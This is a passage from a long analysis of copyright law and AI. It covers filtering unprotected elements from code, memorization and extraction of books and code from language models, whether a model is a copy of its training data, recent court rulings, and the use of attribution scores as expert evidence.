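| Dictated by efficiency (8) | Remove | Little effect, so remove | Mostly remove | Remove the well-known techniques |
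| Dictated by external factors (5) | Remove if the comparison uses other log tools | Little effect if other log tools remain in the data | Mostly remove | Remove if it has the specifications |
| From the public domain (4) | Remove if many projects used the samples | Little effect if the samples remain in the data | Hard to predict | Keep unless it has the code's history |
| Remaining (3) | Keep | Large effect, so keep | Keep unless they appear in most log-report outputs | Probably keep |

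The methods do quite well here, but the example is an easy one because its unprotected features are mostly common and its three other features are rare. Two small changes to the example would break that pattern.

First, suppose the older program's author discovered a much faster way to split large files among processor cores, and nobody else uses it. The method is rare, and a model trained without the older program would be unlikely to produce it. By both signals, it would count as expression. A court should still exclude it from the comparison, because efficiency dictates the method.

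Suppose that 500 other projects have copied the weather categories. The categories are now common, and retraining without only the older program changes little because the model can learn them from the copies. Both signals would suggest that the categories are idiom, although they were original and nothing required anyone to use them. Removing every copy as well before retraining would restore the effect, and counting only programs written before the older one would show that the categories were once rare. Both corrections depend on reliable dates and on knowing who copied whom. Neither would help with the file-splitting method, because it was new.

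### Generating the alternatives

Whether efficiency or external constraints dictated a piece of code depends on the options the programmer had. To decide whether efficiency dictates the file-splitting method, a court has to know how well the program would run with a different method. It can't learn that from the number of programs that use the method, or from a model's dependence on one of those programs.

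Coding models make it practical to look for the alternatives directly. An expert could describe the task without mentioning the disputed feature, have a model write several hundred programs, discard those that fail tests, and measure the speed and memory use of the rest. If every version without the new file-splitting method takes twice as long, that supports filtering it out as functional, however rare it is. If 40 category schemes work equally well, that is evidence against merger for the weather categories, however many projects have copied them.

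Using a model to generate alternative programs would have its own problems. An expert who describes the task too narrowly builds the feature into the description. For example, a request for "seven nested categories" leaves few ways to avoid them. The model may also have learned from the older program or its copies, so the expert should ideally use one trained without them. And a failure to find alternatives may reflect the model's tendencies. If 300 independently generated programs all use a lookup table, one can be 95% confident that this model uses something else at most about 1% of the time, but a person might still think of something better.

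The expert would also need to work out the constraints that the original author faced. A design that looks arbitrary on current hardware may have been the only one that fitted in memory 20 years ago.

Even with a perfect list of alternatives, a court would have to decide how many are enough for protection. In *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble*, the court accepted that there was more than one way to express a set of sweepstakes rules but denied protection because the number was limited. Scheffler and colleagues suggest that their measure could help courts draw this line. It can convert a number of alternatives into bits, but the court would still have to choose the cutoff.

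### What similarity scores for code leave in

Studies of copying by coding models have mostly skipped filtration. In *CodeIPPrompt*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected about four million licensed software projects and built 179,000 prompts from the names, inputs and comments of functions in a sample of the code. They had ten models complete some of these prompts, compared the results with the licensed code using two plagiarism detectors, JPlag and Dolos, and took the higher score.

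The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as potential plagiarism, a threshold they chose after nine experienced programmers judged 200 pairs of programs. In a sample of 50 outputs, the chance that at least one exceeded the threshold was 61% for GPT-4, 64% for Copilot and 99% for four smaller models. These models are now old, but the method's limitations don't depend on the models' age.

The prompt gives a function's name and inputs, and often its purpose. Two programmers who had never seen the original might write similar code from the same prompt, especially if the function is short. The study doesn't measure how often that happens, so it is unclear how much of the similarity comes from copying. It also doesn't remove standard or functional code before scoring. Yu and colleagues treat a breach of licence terms as infringement, but a copyright claim based on a licence still requires the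 defendant to have taken protected expression.

LiCoEval, a 2025 benchmark of licence compliance, sets a higher bar by looking for similarity so striking that independent creation is implausible, and then checks whether the model gives the right licence. Such similarity is better evidence of copying, but not better evidence that the code is protected, because a long table of measured constants could easily pass. *CodeGenLink* (2025), a tool that searches for the likely origin and licence of generated code, also does not determine whether the matching code is protected. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* acknowledges that non-literal infringement is hard to prove in software, largely because courts leave elements such as algorithms unprotected.

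*Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks* (2026) examines whether a fingerprint based on short sequences in a program still works after a language model has paraphrased the code. A fingerprint that survives paraphrasing would help trace the code's origin, but the sequences that survive may be the ones the program's function requires. Low similarity scores can also mislead, which is the subject of *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026).

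### Protecting what the computer ignores

All of these methods would be easier to build if the law said more precisely what is expressive about code. *What Is Copyrightable in Software?* (Duan, 2026), an article in the *George Washington Law Review*, proposes an answer. Duan wants to reconcile copyright in programs with the exclusion of methods of operation, and so bases protection on "communicative elements", which meet two conditions:

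- They don't affect the program's outputs, the order of its operations or the contents of its memory.
- The programmer intends them to affect how human readers understand or experience the code.

Comments and spacing meet both conditions. The order in which a programmer declares variables or functions also meets them when the language allows a choice, as do the choice between two ways of writing the same instruction and the names of variables used only inside one function. For example, a function that calculates the volume of a cylinder works the same way whether the programmer names its inputs "height" and "radius" or "jelly" and "airplane", though the first version is easier to read.

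According to Duan, function names aren't protected expression, because other programs use them to call the functions. The division of a program into functions isn't protected either, because the processor has to perform extra steps to move between them. Duan also excludes the arrangement of data structures.

A communicative element is usually too slight to be protected alone, so an owner would need to show copying of a substantial combination. Variable names that many programmers use may also be unprotected because they have become standard. Duan presents the theory as an addition to the *Altai* test, so courts would still apply the test's other filters.

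The first condition appeals for an automated filter because software could test it by renaming a variable or moving a comment, recompiling the program and checking whether the computer still performs the same operations. The test would need some care because compilers may keep variable names for debugging. Its result can also change over time. Duan notes that two ways of building a list in Python used to be equivalent, but newer versions may run them differently.

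Under this theory, the shared helper functions and order of checks in the calendar dispute would be excluded as operational, leaving only the odd variable name, which is too little by itself. In the log example, the theory could exclude all three features that survived the ordinary filter. The unusual order in which the modules assemble the report affects the order of operations, and the order of the fields in the event record affects memory. The weather categories affect the output if the program prints them in its reports, though the printed text might have some protection of its own. Duan expects that literal copying of source code would usually still infringe, but owners would find it much harder to claim protection for structure.

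This goes further than current law. The Federal Circuit's ruling in *Oracle* protected function names and the organization of packages, which Duan considers operational. The theory would also make copyright easy to avoid, since a language model can rename variables and reword comments in seconds. That is a serious drawback if copyright is meant to reward the work of designing software, but less of one if the aim is to keep functions free for everyone, as Walker thought in *Altai*.

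The usual similarity tools discard much of what Duan's theory would protect and measure mostly what it would leave unprotected. JPlag ignores variable names and formatting, and Dolos compares the grammatical structure of code.

One example in the *Doe v. GitHub* complaint is a generated function that tests whether a number is even by repeatedly subtracting two. It matched a textbook's function except for its line breaks, which the plaintiffs dismissed as cosmetic. Duan replies that line breaks are communicative, while most of the obvious similarities, such as the conditions and their order, are part of the method of operation. Repeated subtraction is an odd way to test for evenness, so it is good evidence that the function came from the textbook, even if copyright doesn't protect it.

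### How much of filtration could software do?

The best argument for a partial technical filter is that much of filtration depends on facts that courts already get from experts. These include whether the date reader appeared in an earlier public-domain program, whether the file format requires a particular field name, and how much slower the program is without the lookup table. Software could search dated archives, check specifications and run alternatives for thousands of elements, and both sides could inspect the results.

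A defendant could present such results under the procedure in *SAS*, and even inconclusive ones could be useful. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren see a similar role for originality scores. They suggest that courts require less similarity when the copied work is more original, instead of applying a yes-or-no test.

Those who see filtration as a legal judgment can answer that its hardest parts are choices rather than facts of this kind. Someone has to choose the level of abstraction and the relevant date, define "efficient", and decide how few alternatives are too few. Cohen treats substantial similarity and the boundary of ideas as inputs to the mathematics that must come from the law, and suspects that precise definitions may be impossible. Whoever builds an automated filter still makes these choices when selecting the comparison data, the prompt and the threshold, and a judge may not notice them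 there.

AI-assisted programming adds another such choice. In *Copyrightability and Scope of Protection for AI-Assisted Works*, Skaist (2026) proposes that courts also filter out whatever an AI system contributed to the plaintiff's work, since US copyright protects only human authorship. If the calendar programmer had used an assistant, project records might show which lines it wrote, but a court would still have to decide how much human editing makes those lines the programmer's own expression.

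These objections rule out an automatic verdict, but a filter could still gather evidence. It would be more reliable for excluding elements than for showing that they are protected. If a routine appears in an older public-domain program, or has no workable alternative, there is a specific reason to exclude it. If the search finds no such reason, the routine may be protected, or the search may have missed something. Attribution would be most useful here for showing which parts of an output depended most on the plaintiff's work, so that experts know which to examine first.

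## Is a model that has memorized a work a copy of it?

A developer who distributes a model containing the calendar library's code could infringe the programmer's copyright even if the model never writes a calendar function. Under US law, a copy is a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate the work, directly or with the help of a machine. A DVD of a film is a copy, although people need a player to watch it. Nobody can read a program in a model's parameters either, so researchers look for evidence of it in what the model can produce.

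### Three ways to measure memorization

A model has memorized a training example if it retains enough detail for someone to recover all or much of the example from it. The usual test is extraction. Researchers give the model the beginning of a passage from its training data, have it add the most probable token at each step, and check whether the continuation matches the original exactly.

This gives a yes-or-no answer. But AI services often choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a match on one try and fail on the next. Probabilistic extraction measures how likely a match is. If the prompt is the first $a$ tokens of a passage $z$ and the continuation is the next $j$ tokens, the probability of an exact match on one try is

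$$p_z=\prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} p_\theta(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}).$$

Researchers can use a model's token probabilities to calculate its chance of reproducing a passage exactly, without generating any text. This chance falls quickly as the passage gets longer. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.9 has about a 0.5% chance of reproducing 50 tokens and about a 0.003% chance of reproducing 100.

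If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one match in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p_z)^n.$$

With $p_z=0.1\%$, the chance of getting the exact continuation at least once in 1,000 tries is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, and it reaches 90% after about 2,300 tries. A small probability can still matter for a popular service. If a million people each sent such a prompt once, about 1,000 would receive the exact continuation.

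Counterfactual memorization is an attribution measure. It compares how well models predict a passage $x$ when they are trained with it and without it, averaged over many training runs:

$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(x;\theta_{-x})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(x;\theta)\big].$$

This is the usual retraining comparison with the same passage as both the training example and the output, so it measures the passage's influence on itself.

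Extraction and counterfactual memorization can disagree. In the example of ten copies of a passage, removing one copy changes nothing, so that copy's counterfactual memorization is zero even though the model produces the passage 95% of the time. Conversely, Banaei and colleagues found that training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average. Over 50 tokens, that multiplies the chance of an exact match by about 2.7, which makes no practical difference if the chance was only one in a trillion. Extraction is closer to the legal definition of a copy, which depends on whether people can get the work out of the object, while counterfactual memorization is more useful for finding out how the work got into the model.

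### Books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have used for training. They picked half the books at random, and the other half included popular titles, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

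The researchers took a 100-token passage starting about every ten characters in each book, prompted the model with the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50. They counted a continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. The table shows how much of two books was covered by continuations that met each of three higher thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

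| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
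| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the models memorized little or nothing of most of the books, so an average can be very misleading. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Models of similar size also differed on the same book. At the 0.1% threshold, the researchers could extract about 49% of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 6% from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% from DeepSeek V1 67B.

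Longer prompts extracted more text. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the share that could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. To check whether the long prompts themselves gave the text away, Cooper and colleagues repeated the test on books published after the Llama models were trained, and on Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. Only copyright notices and widely quoted passages passed the threshold, however long the prompt was. Even with 800 tokens of a novel as a prompt, a model can't predict the next 50 exactly unless they were in its training data.

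To extract a whole book this way, someone would need to supply about half of it as prompts. So Cooper and colleagues also tried to extract *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B in one continuous run. They gave the model the first few words of the opening chapter and had it continue from its own output, and their program supplied a heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They stress that this is an extreme case. The models are also no longer current, so the percentages may be quite different for today's.

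Differences in how much a model memorizes of each book are a problem for class actions, in which one lawsuit represents many owners who must share common legal and factual issues. Kadrey and Ta-Nehisi Coates were both plaintiffs in the case against Meta. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost nothing of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* but most of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. If the claim is that the model contains the plaintiffs' books, Coates has evidence for it and Kadrey has almost none.

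### Training decisions and memorization

Comparing finished models doesn't show why one memorized more than another. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how particular training decisions affected Pythia. Its training data combines 22 datasets, and the people who assembled it repeated some of them up to three times to give them extra weight.

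They had also held back randomly chosen documents for testing, so chance decided whether a Wikipedia article appeared in the training data several times or not at all. Wei and colleagues compared up to 1,000 training documents and up to 1,000 held-out documents from every dataset. They measured the loss, the loss on the least probable tokens alone, and how accurately the model completed ten-token continuations. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model did only slightly better on the training documents, and the gap was small compared with the differences between datasets. The researchers concluded that upweighting a document had little effect on whether Pythia memorized it.

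Because the split was random, this is a good estimate of the average effect, and it comes close to measuring counterfactual memorization without retraining. But the average would barely have moved if Pythia had completely memorized one document in 1,000, and such cases matter most in court. Pythia also memorized far less of *Harry Potter* than the Llama models did, so the result may not apply to them. In its lawsuit against Microsoft, the *New York Times* alleges that its articles received extra weight in training. The Pythia result suggests that the newspaper would need to measure the effect of this weighting, because extra weight doesn't necessarily lead to memorization.

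Wei and colleagues also estimated the effect of leaving a whole dataset out of Pythia's training data. For a typical snippet from each dataset, they counted the similar snippets in the training data, then fitted a line that predicts the loss from that count. Removing a dataset lowers the count, so they used the line to estimate the new loss. For most datasets the predicted change was small, because other datasets contained plenty of similar text. The change was most noticeable for court opinions and biomedical papers. This method takes much less computation than retraining but provides much weaker evidence, since the line was fitted to 22 points and nobody retrained Pythia to check it. The researchers recommend it mainly for deciding which retraining experiments to run.

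Wei and colleagues propose that courts considering fair use should ask whether a developer's training decisions substantially increased memorization of copyrighted data. Once the plaintiff had shown copying during training, the developer would have to disclose how it trained the model and analyze the effects. The plaintiff could then point out unfair decisions or gaps in the analysis. This would make the developer, which has the records, responsible for the analysis, and it would give developers a reason to hold back random samples of their data for later tests. But the proposal concerns whether copying is excusable, and a court could apply it without deciding whether the model is a copy. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that the memorization scores count facts and boilerplate as well as expression.

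### Is the work inside the model?

In a 2025 law review article, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argued that, under copyright law, a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized. By their definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. The information must then be in the parameters because "there is nowhere else it could be," a line that Cooper and colleagues quote.

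This is narrower than some plaintiffs' claim that a model is a copy of everything in its training data. The programmer couldn't rely on the narrower claim just by proving that the developer trained on the calendar library.

The copyright scholar Matthew Sag stresses that memorization is unusual. He argues that training breaks works down into abstract features, so most outputs are too remote from any one work to infringe it. The book results mostly support him, but an owner whose work was memorized can still sue over it, however rare memorization is.

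*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* disputes that recovering a text from a model shows that the model contains a copy. It concedes that some models do contain copies, such as a nearest-neighbour program, which has to store its training examples because it answers by looking up the most similar ones. But it argues that courts have considered how easily people can retrieve a work, as well as whether the information exists. An encrypted PDF contains the same information as an ordinary one, yet it arguably isn't a copy if nobody has the key. An expert with special tools and prior knowledge may still be able to reconstruct a deleted file from a hard drive. Researchers have reconstructed pictures from scans of people's brains, but nobody would say that the brain contains a copy.

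The paper adds that researchers who extract text usually supply a lot of prior knowledge. Cooper and colleagues, for instance, extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* from models by prompting them with other passages from the book.

The *Harry Potter* experiment weakens this objection. The opening words and a series of chapter headings can't contain 304 pages, and the researchers ran the model with standard software. For that book, Llama 3.1 70B works much like a PDF that is awkward to open. The control experiments also show that longer prompts help a model retrieve text without supplying it. But the comparison with a deleted file fits better when a passage comes out once in 1,000 tries and the person trying needs the original to recognize it. A court would have to draw a line somewhere between these cases by deciding how much effort is too much, and the statute doesn't set a limit.

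*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* also emphasizes the user's role. In a case about Cablevision's remote video recorder, the court held that the subscribers who chose the programmes made the copies, because the system only carried out their commands. On this reasoning, a person who sends a model thousands of prompts until it outputs a novel may be the one who copies it. Cooper and colleagues partly agree. They think the case against the developer is strong if simple prompts produce infringing text and weaker if a plaintiff's lawyer had to work hard to get it.

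That is a good argument about who is responsible for an output, but it is less persuasive about the model, because the user had no part in training or distributing it. If the parameters already contain a copy, the developer put it there before the user typed anything.

Other scholars object that a purely physical test misses the purpose of copyright. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* cites Bracha's view that encoding a work in parameters is a physical event outside the expressive domain that copyright protects, since nobody reads or enjoys the work in that form. This view would excuse a model that held the calendar library but never output it. It would be a weaker defense if users could easily extract the library.

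### If the model is a copy

Cooper and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.1 70B may be a derivative work of *Harry Potter* because it contains a substantial amount of the book's protected expression. A court could excuse the copying as fair use. The argument for fair use is stronger when a company keeps a model on its own servers and prevents it from outputting what it has memorized, because the copy is then only a step towards new text. If the company releases the parameters, the model is the product, and every download might count as distributing the book. In May 2025, people downloaded Llama 3.1 70B about 105,000 times from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

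Copyright owners can claim up to $150,000 in statutory damages for each infringed work, and courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. Cooper and colleagues note that the law could therefore treat openly released models more harshly than closed ones that memorized just as much, and see no good policy reason for it. They suggest that lawmakers might protect open models, though perhaps not when a developer made choices known to increase memorization substantially, such as deliberately repeating particular books in the training data.

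### Rulings in Munich, London and San Francisco

In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite results days apart. A regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters. The case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce. The judges held that the models had memorized the lyrics and that memorizing them was itself a reproduction under copyright law. According to *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, the judges relied heavily on computer science research.

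In the London case, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, accused Stability AI of copying its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, but it still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Briffa's *Practical issues flowing from Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible could be an infringing article but found that the model did not store or reproduce Getty's images. Using infringing copies to make something doesn't make the product an infringing copy, and the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of the works, as quoted by Sidley (2025).

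Some of the conflict may come from the evidence. The Munich court had lyrics that the models could output. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* reports that Getty got Stable Diffusion to generate its trademark with prompts that imitated the exact structure of Getty's real captions, but a trademark on a generated picture doesn't show that the model contains any particular photograph. The judge might have found differently if Getty had been able to extract its photographs.

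The Munich court went further at the end of July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that the court barred Suno from producing close imitations of six well-known German songs without permission. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges found separate infringements in training the model, in its memorization of the songs, in offering it to the public and in its outputs. They compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some of the original but still count as copies. Because the training took place in the United States, the judges applied US law to it and wrote 30 pages on fair use.

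The JPEG comparison answers the objection that parameters are only statistics, since a JPEG file also consists of numbers that a program has to decode. But a JPEG file is made from one picture, which standard software can reproduce every time, while a model's parameters come from a huge number of works, most of which can't be recovered. The comparison is therefore reasonable for the six songs but would be misleading for the rest of Suno's training data.

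The London ruling may be overturned. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, according to Chambers. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case.

The EU's highest court also has its first generative AI case, a dispute over Google's Gemini. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the court a nonbinding opinion on November 3, 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries*). Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* says he suggested that Google could be liable for responses that infringe copyright in news articles.

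In September 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *Doe v. GitHub* that Copilot creates new works, but it did not find that those works are original. An output can be new in the sense that it never carried a notice and still reproduce someone's code exactly. Miller recounts the programmers' allegation that Copilot sometimes produces "identical copies" of code from its training data, with examples that match their own code almost word for word.

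The programmers had only three claims left, one about the notices and two for breach of contract. The appeal dealt only with the notices, so the judges did not decide whether Copilot's outputs infringe copyright in the ordinary way or whether the model is a copy of the programmers' code.

### Memorized code

Cooper and colleagues tested books, and their threshold may not work for code. A 0.1% chance of producing 50 tokens exactly means an average probability of about 87% per token. Their controls showed that models don't reach this level on unfamiliar prose, but code is often more predictable. Suppose the calendar library contains a routine function for reading dates, and a good coding model that has never seen it gives its tokens an average probability of 90%. The chance of matching 50 tokens exactly is then about 0.5%, and the test would wrongly count the function as memorized.

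An expert would need other code as a control, such as calendar libraries written after the model's training ended. An even better control would be a similar model trained without the library and its copies. If that model produces the date function just as easily, the original model's ability to produce it is poor evidence of memorization. But if the original model completes the recurring-event function, including its odd variable name, on half of its tries and the other model almost never does, the original has very probably memorized it.

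Boilerplate can raise the score even when there are no false positives. Suppose each file in the library has 4,000 characters and begins with a 1,100-character open-source licence. Any model trained on public code has probably memorized the licence, so at least 27.5% of the library would count as extractable, even if the model retains none of the programmer's own code. The book controls had the same problem on a smaller scale, since copyright notices passed the threshold in books that were not in the models' training data. The expert should remove such text before calculating the percentage, just as a court would filter it out before comparing two programs.

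The test can also miss copying because it requires an exact match. It finds nothing if the model always renames the variables but keeps the library's helper functions and order of checks. This is a smaller problem for code than for novels. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* notes that works made up mostly of functional elements get "thin" protection, which covers only identical or nearly identical copying. But courts that apply *Altai* can also protect a program's structure, and a low extraction score doesn't rule out copying of that structure.

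Extraction can't show whether the model learned the function from the original library or from one of the thousand projects that copied it. If the programmer can prove they wrote the function, this hardly matters for a claim that the model is a copy, because the model contains their expression either way.

Suppose an expert can extract 60% of the library. Licences, required field names and passages that the control model also produces account for 56 percentage points of that, which leaves 4% of the library, mostly the recurring-event function. The programmer could argue that the model contains a copy of that 4%. The court would still have to decide how much of the function copyright protects, and whether it is important enough to the library to count as a substantial part.

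## What would it take to use attribution scores in court?

In federal court, an expert may tell the jury that the odd variable name came from the calendar library only if the judge allows it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury or judge, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The "more likely than not" standard has been in the rule's text since 2023. Before then, many courts had left doubts about reliability to the jury, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules.

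Judges assess reliability with questions from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a Supreme Court case about whether a nausea drug caused birth defects. They ask whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether any standards control how experts use it, and whether people in the field generally accept it. A judge can still admit evidence from a method that falls short on one of these.

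Proposed Rule 707 would apply the Rule 702 requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. After mixed public comments, the committee redrafted the rule in May 2026 but decided to study it further instead of advancing it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

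The delay hardly matters for attribution, because a party would almost certainly need an expert to explain an influence score. Experts must already show that the AI tools they use are reliable, as the law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes in an abstract posted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). But the note to the draft rule is a useful guide to what a judge might ask. It suggests considering whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the other side have access to the system.

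### How a score would fare

Attribution does best on testability. Retraining provides a definite check, and researchers have published the results of many such checks, including the bad ones.

The error rate is a bigger problem. A judge can't tell from a correlation of 0.4 with retraining how often the method would name the calendar library as the source of a function that didn't depend on it. The closest thing to an error rate comes from Yu and colleagues' experiment with invented facts, where the share of true sources found in one setting ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the calculation. An expert who could choose the calculation after seeing the results could largely determine the answer.

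The best-validated scores are also for fine-tuning rather than pretraining. MAGIC was accurate for fine-tuning but not for a long training run from scratch, and LoRIF's scores for a 70-billion-parameter model couldn't be checked by retraining. None of these tests covers the pretraining of a model the size of a commercial coding assistant, which is the first objection the developer's lawyers would raise.

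A court would also ask whether a second expert would name the same works. Two honest experts might well name different ones. Lee and colleagues found almost no correlation between rankings from different training runs, and Schoenegger and Roth found almost none between two gradient-based methods that are supposed to measure the same thing. The disagreement may be smaller for a memorized passage, where training should have a large effect, but someone would have to demonstrate that.

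An expert would have a better chance with a narrower question. Suppose the developer trains a smaller version of its model on data that includes 100 newly written functions, and holds back another 100 of the same kind. The expert fixes every setting in advance, then uses the method to identify which functions the model learned from. If it identifies 85 of the 100 included functions and wrongly names 2 of the others, the court has two error rates it can understand, 15% for misses and 2% for false identifications. The sample is still small, so even if the method made no false identifications in 100 tries, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. The expert would also have to justify applying the result to the full-sized model.

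### What experts have offered so far

The measurements in recent US cases are simpler than influence functions. Experts have mostly prompted models and searched their outputs.

The largest example is the authors' case against OpenAI in New York. For the purposes of its September 2026 motion, OpenAI did not dispute that it had used at least one of the authors' books in training, so membership inference wasn't needed on that point. The parties argued about how much of the books' text ChatGPT reproduces. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for text from 212 books and found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim passages. All but two were 32 words or fewer, and the longest was 122 words. The authors searched 108 million conversations and found 31.

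The authors' expert also sent the models more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of which gave a passage from a book and asked for the continuation. The longest continuous stretch he got back was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62% of the book.

These are one side's figures, and they measure different things. The conversation logs show what ordinary users received, which matters for whether ChatGPT substitutes for the books. They are poor evidence of what the models memorized, because OpenAI trained its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filtered their outputs. The denominator also favors OpenAI, because most of the conversations it counts have nothing to do with these books. If one conversation in 10,000 concerned them, the rate would be 14 passages in 2,000 conversations, or 0.7%.

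The 5.3 million prompts are closer to a memorization test. But the length of the longest stretch doesn't show how much of a book the expert recovered in total, which Cooper and colleagues measured for open models.

The public can't easily check the authors' side. The section of *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) arguing that the models reproduce the authors' books for users is almost entirely redacted. The sealed expert reports may contain more sophisticated measurements. Judge Stein has already excluded evidence in this case. In October he struck a supplemental report by one of the authors' experts and barred a study of how AI-written books dilute the market (PayAuthors, *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report*, 2026).

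In the news publishers' parallel cases, OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken (PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026)). Both numbers could be right, because OpenAI's is about outputs and the publishers' is about training.

A dispute in California is more directly about method. Authors are suing Databricks and MosaicML over models trained on Books3. The defendants want to exclude a witness who, they say, asked ChatGPT whether a model had memorized works and then parroted its answers (Mealey's, *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert*, 2026). In August, apparently in the same case, a proposed class of authors in a San Francisco court defended an expert who had used a language model as an evaluator, arguing that he easily met a low standard for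 admissibility (Mealey's, *Authors*, 2026). The court has scheduled a summary judgment hearing for December 18 (PayAuthors, *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML*, 2026).

An expert can reasonably use a language model to sort thousands of outputs, but should also have people label a sample without seeing the model's answers, and report how often their labels differ from the model's. Without that check, the defendants have the better argument, because cross-examining the expert wouldn't reveal why ChatGPT answered as it did. If the expert's opinion covers authors' styles as well as their works, as Mealey's describes it, the part about style wouldn't help a jury decide infringement even if the measurement were accurate, because copyright doesn't protect style.

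Judges also need to know which outputs a measurement covers, because an influence score for one output is very weak evidence about the others. In late October 2026, the judge in the music publishers' case against Anthropic complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

### Who may speak to what

Experts have long been able to testify about factual copying, so an attribution expert could explain why the recurring-event function probably came from the library. The expert could also help with filtration, for example by showing how many older projects in the training data contain the same date routine.

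Courts are more cautious about using experts in the final comparison. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), a music case, the Second Circuit allowed expert testimony on copying but left unlawful appropriation to the reaction of ordinary listeners. In *Altai*, it relaxed this rule for software because an ordinary person can't read source code, and let trial judges decide how much expert help they need, including in the comparison. In the Ninth Circuit, experts can assist only with the extrinsic test.

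In either circuit, the attribution expert should not tell the jury that the function infringes, because the expert hasn't measured that. OpenAI concedes in its brief that nothing in pretraining lets a model separate common idioms from popular copyrighted passages, and a score calculated from the same gradients can't separate them either.

A precise number could still mislead a jury. A juror who hears that removing the library lowers a function's probability by 94% may conclude that the function is 94% copied. Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. The judge could instead admit the evidence and warn the jury that a machine's output is not necessarily reliable just because a machine produced it. The draft note to Rule 707 recommends this warning for AI evidence offered without an expert.

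### Weights, data and logs

An expert can't calculate an influence score from chat logs, so the programmer would need access to the developer's model and training files.

A protective order, which limits who can see confidential material, can deal with secrecy. Software companies already let the other side's experts read source code under such orders, often on a computer with no internet connection. That computer would be too slow for a large model, because calculating a gradient for every passage in the training data takes about as much computation as a full pass of training. The programmer's expert would probably have to use the developer's own machines.

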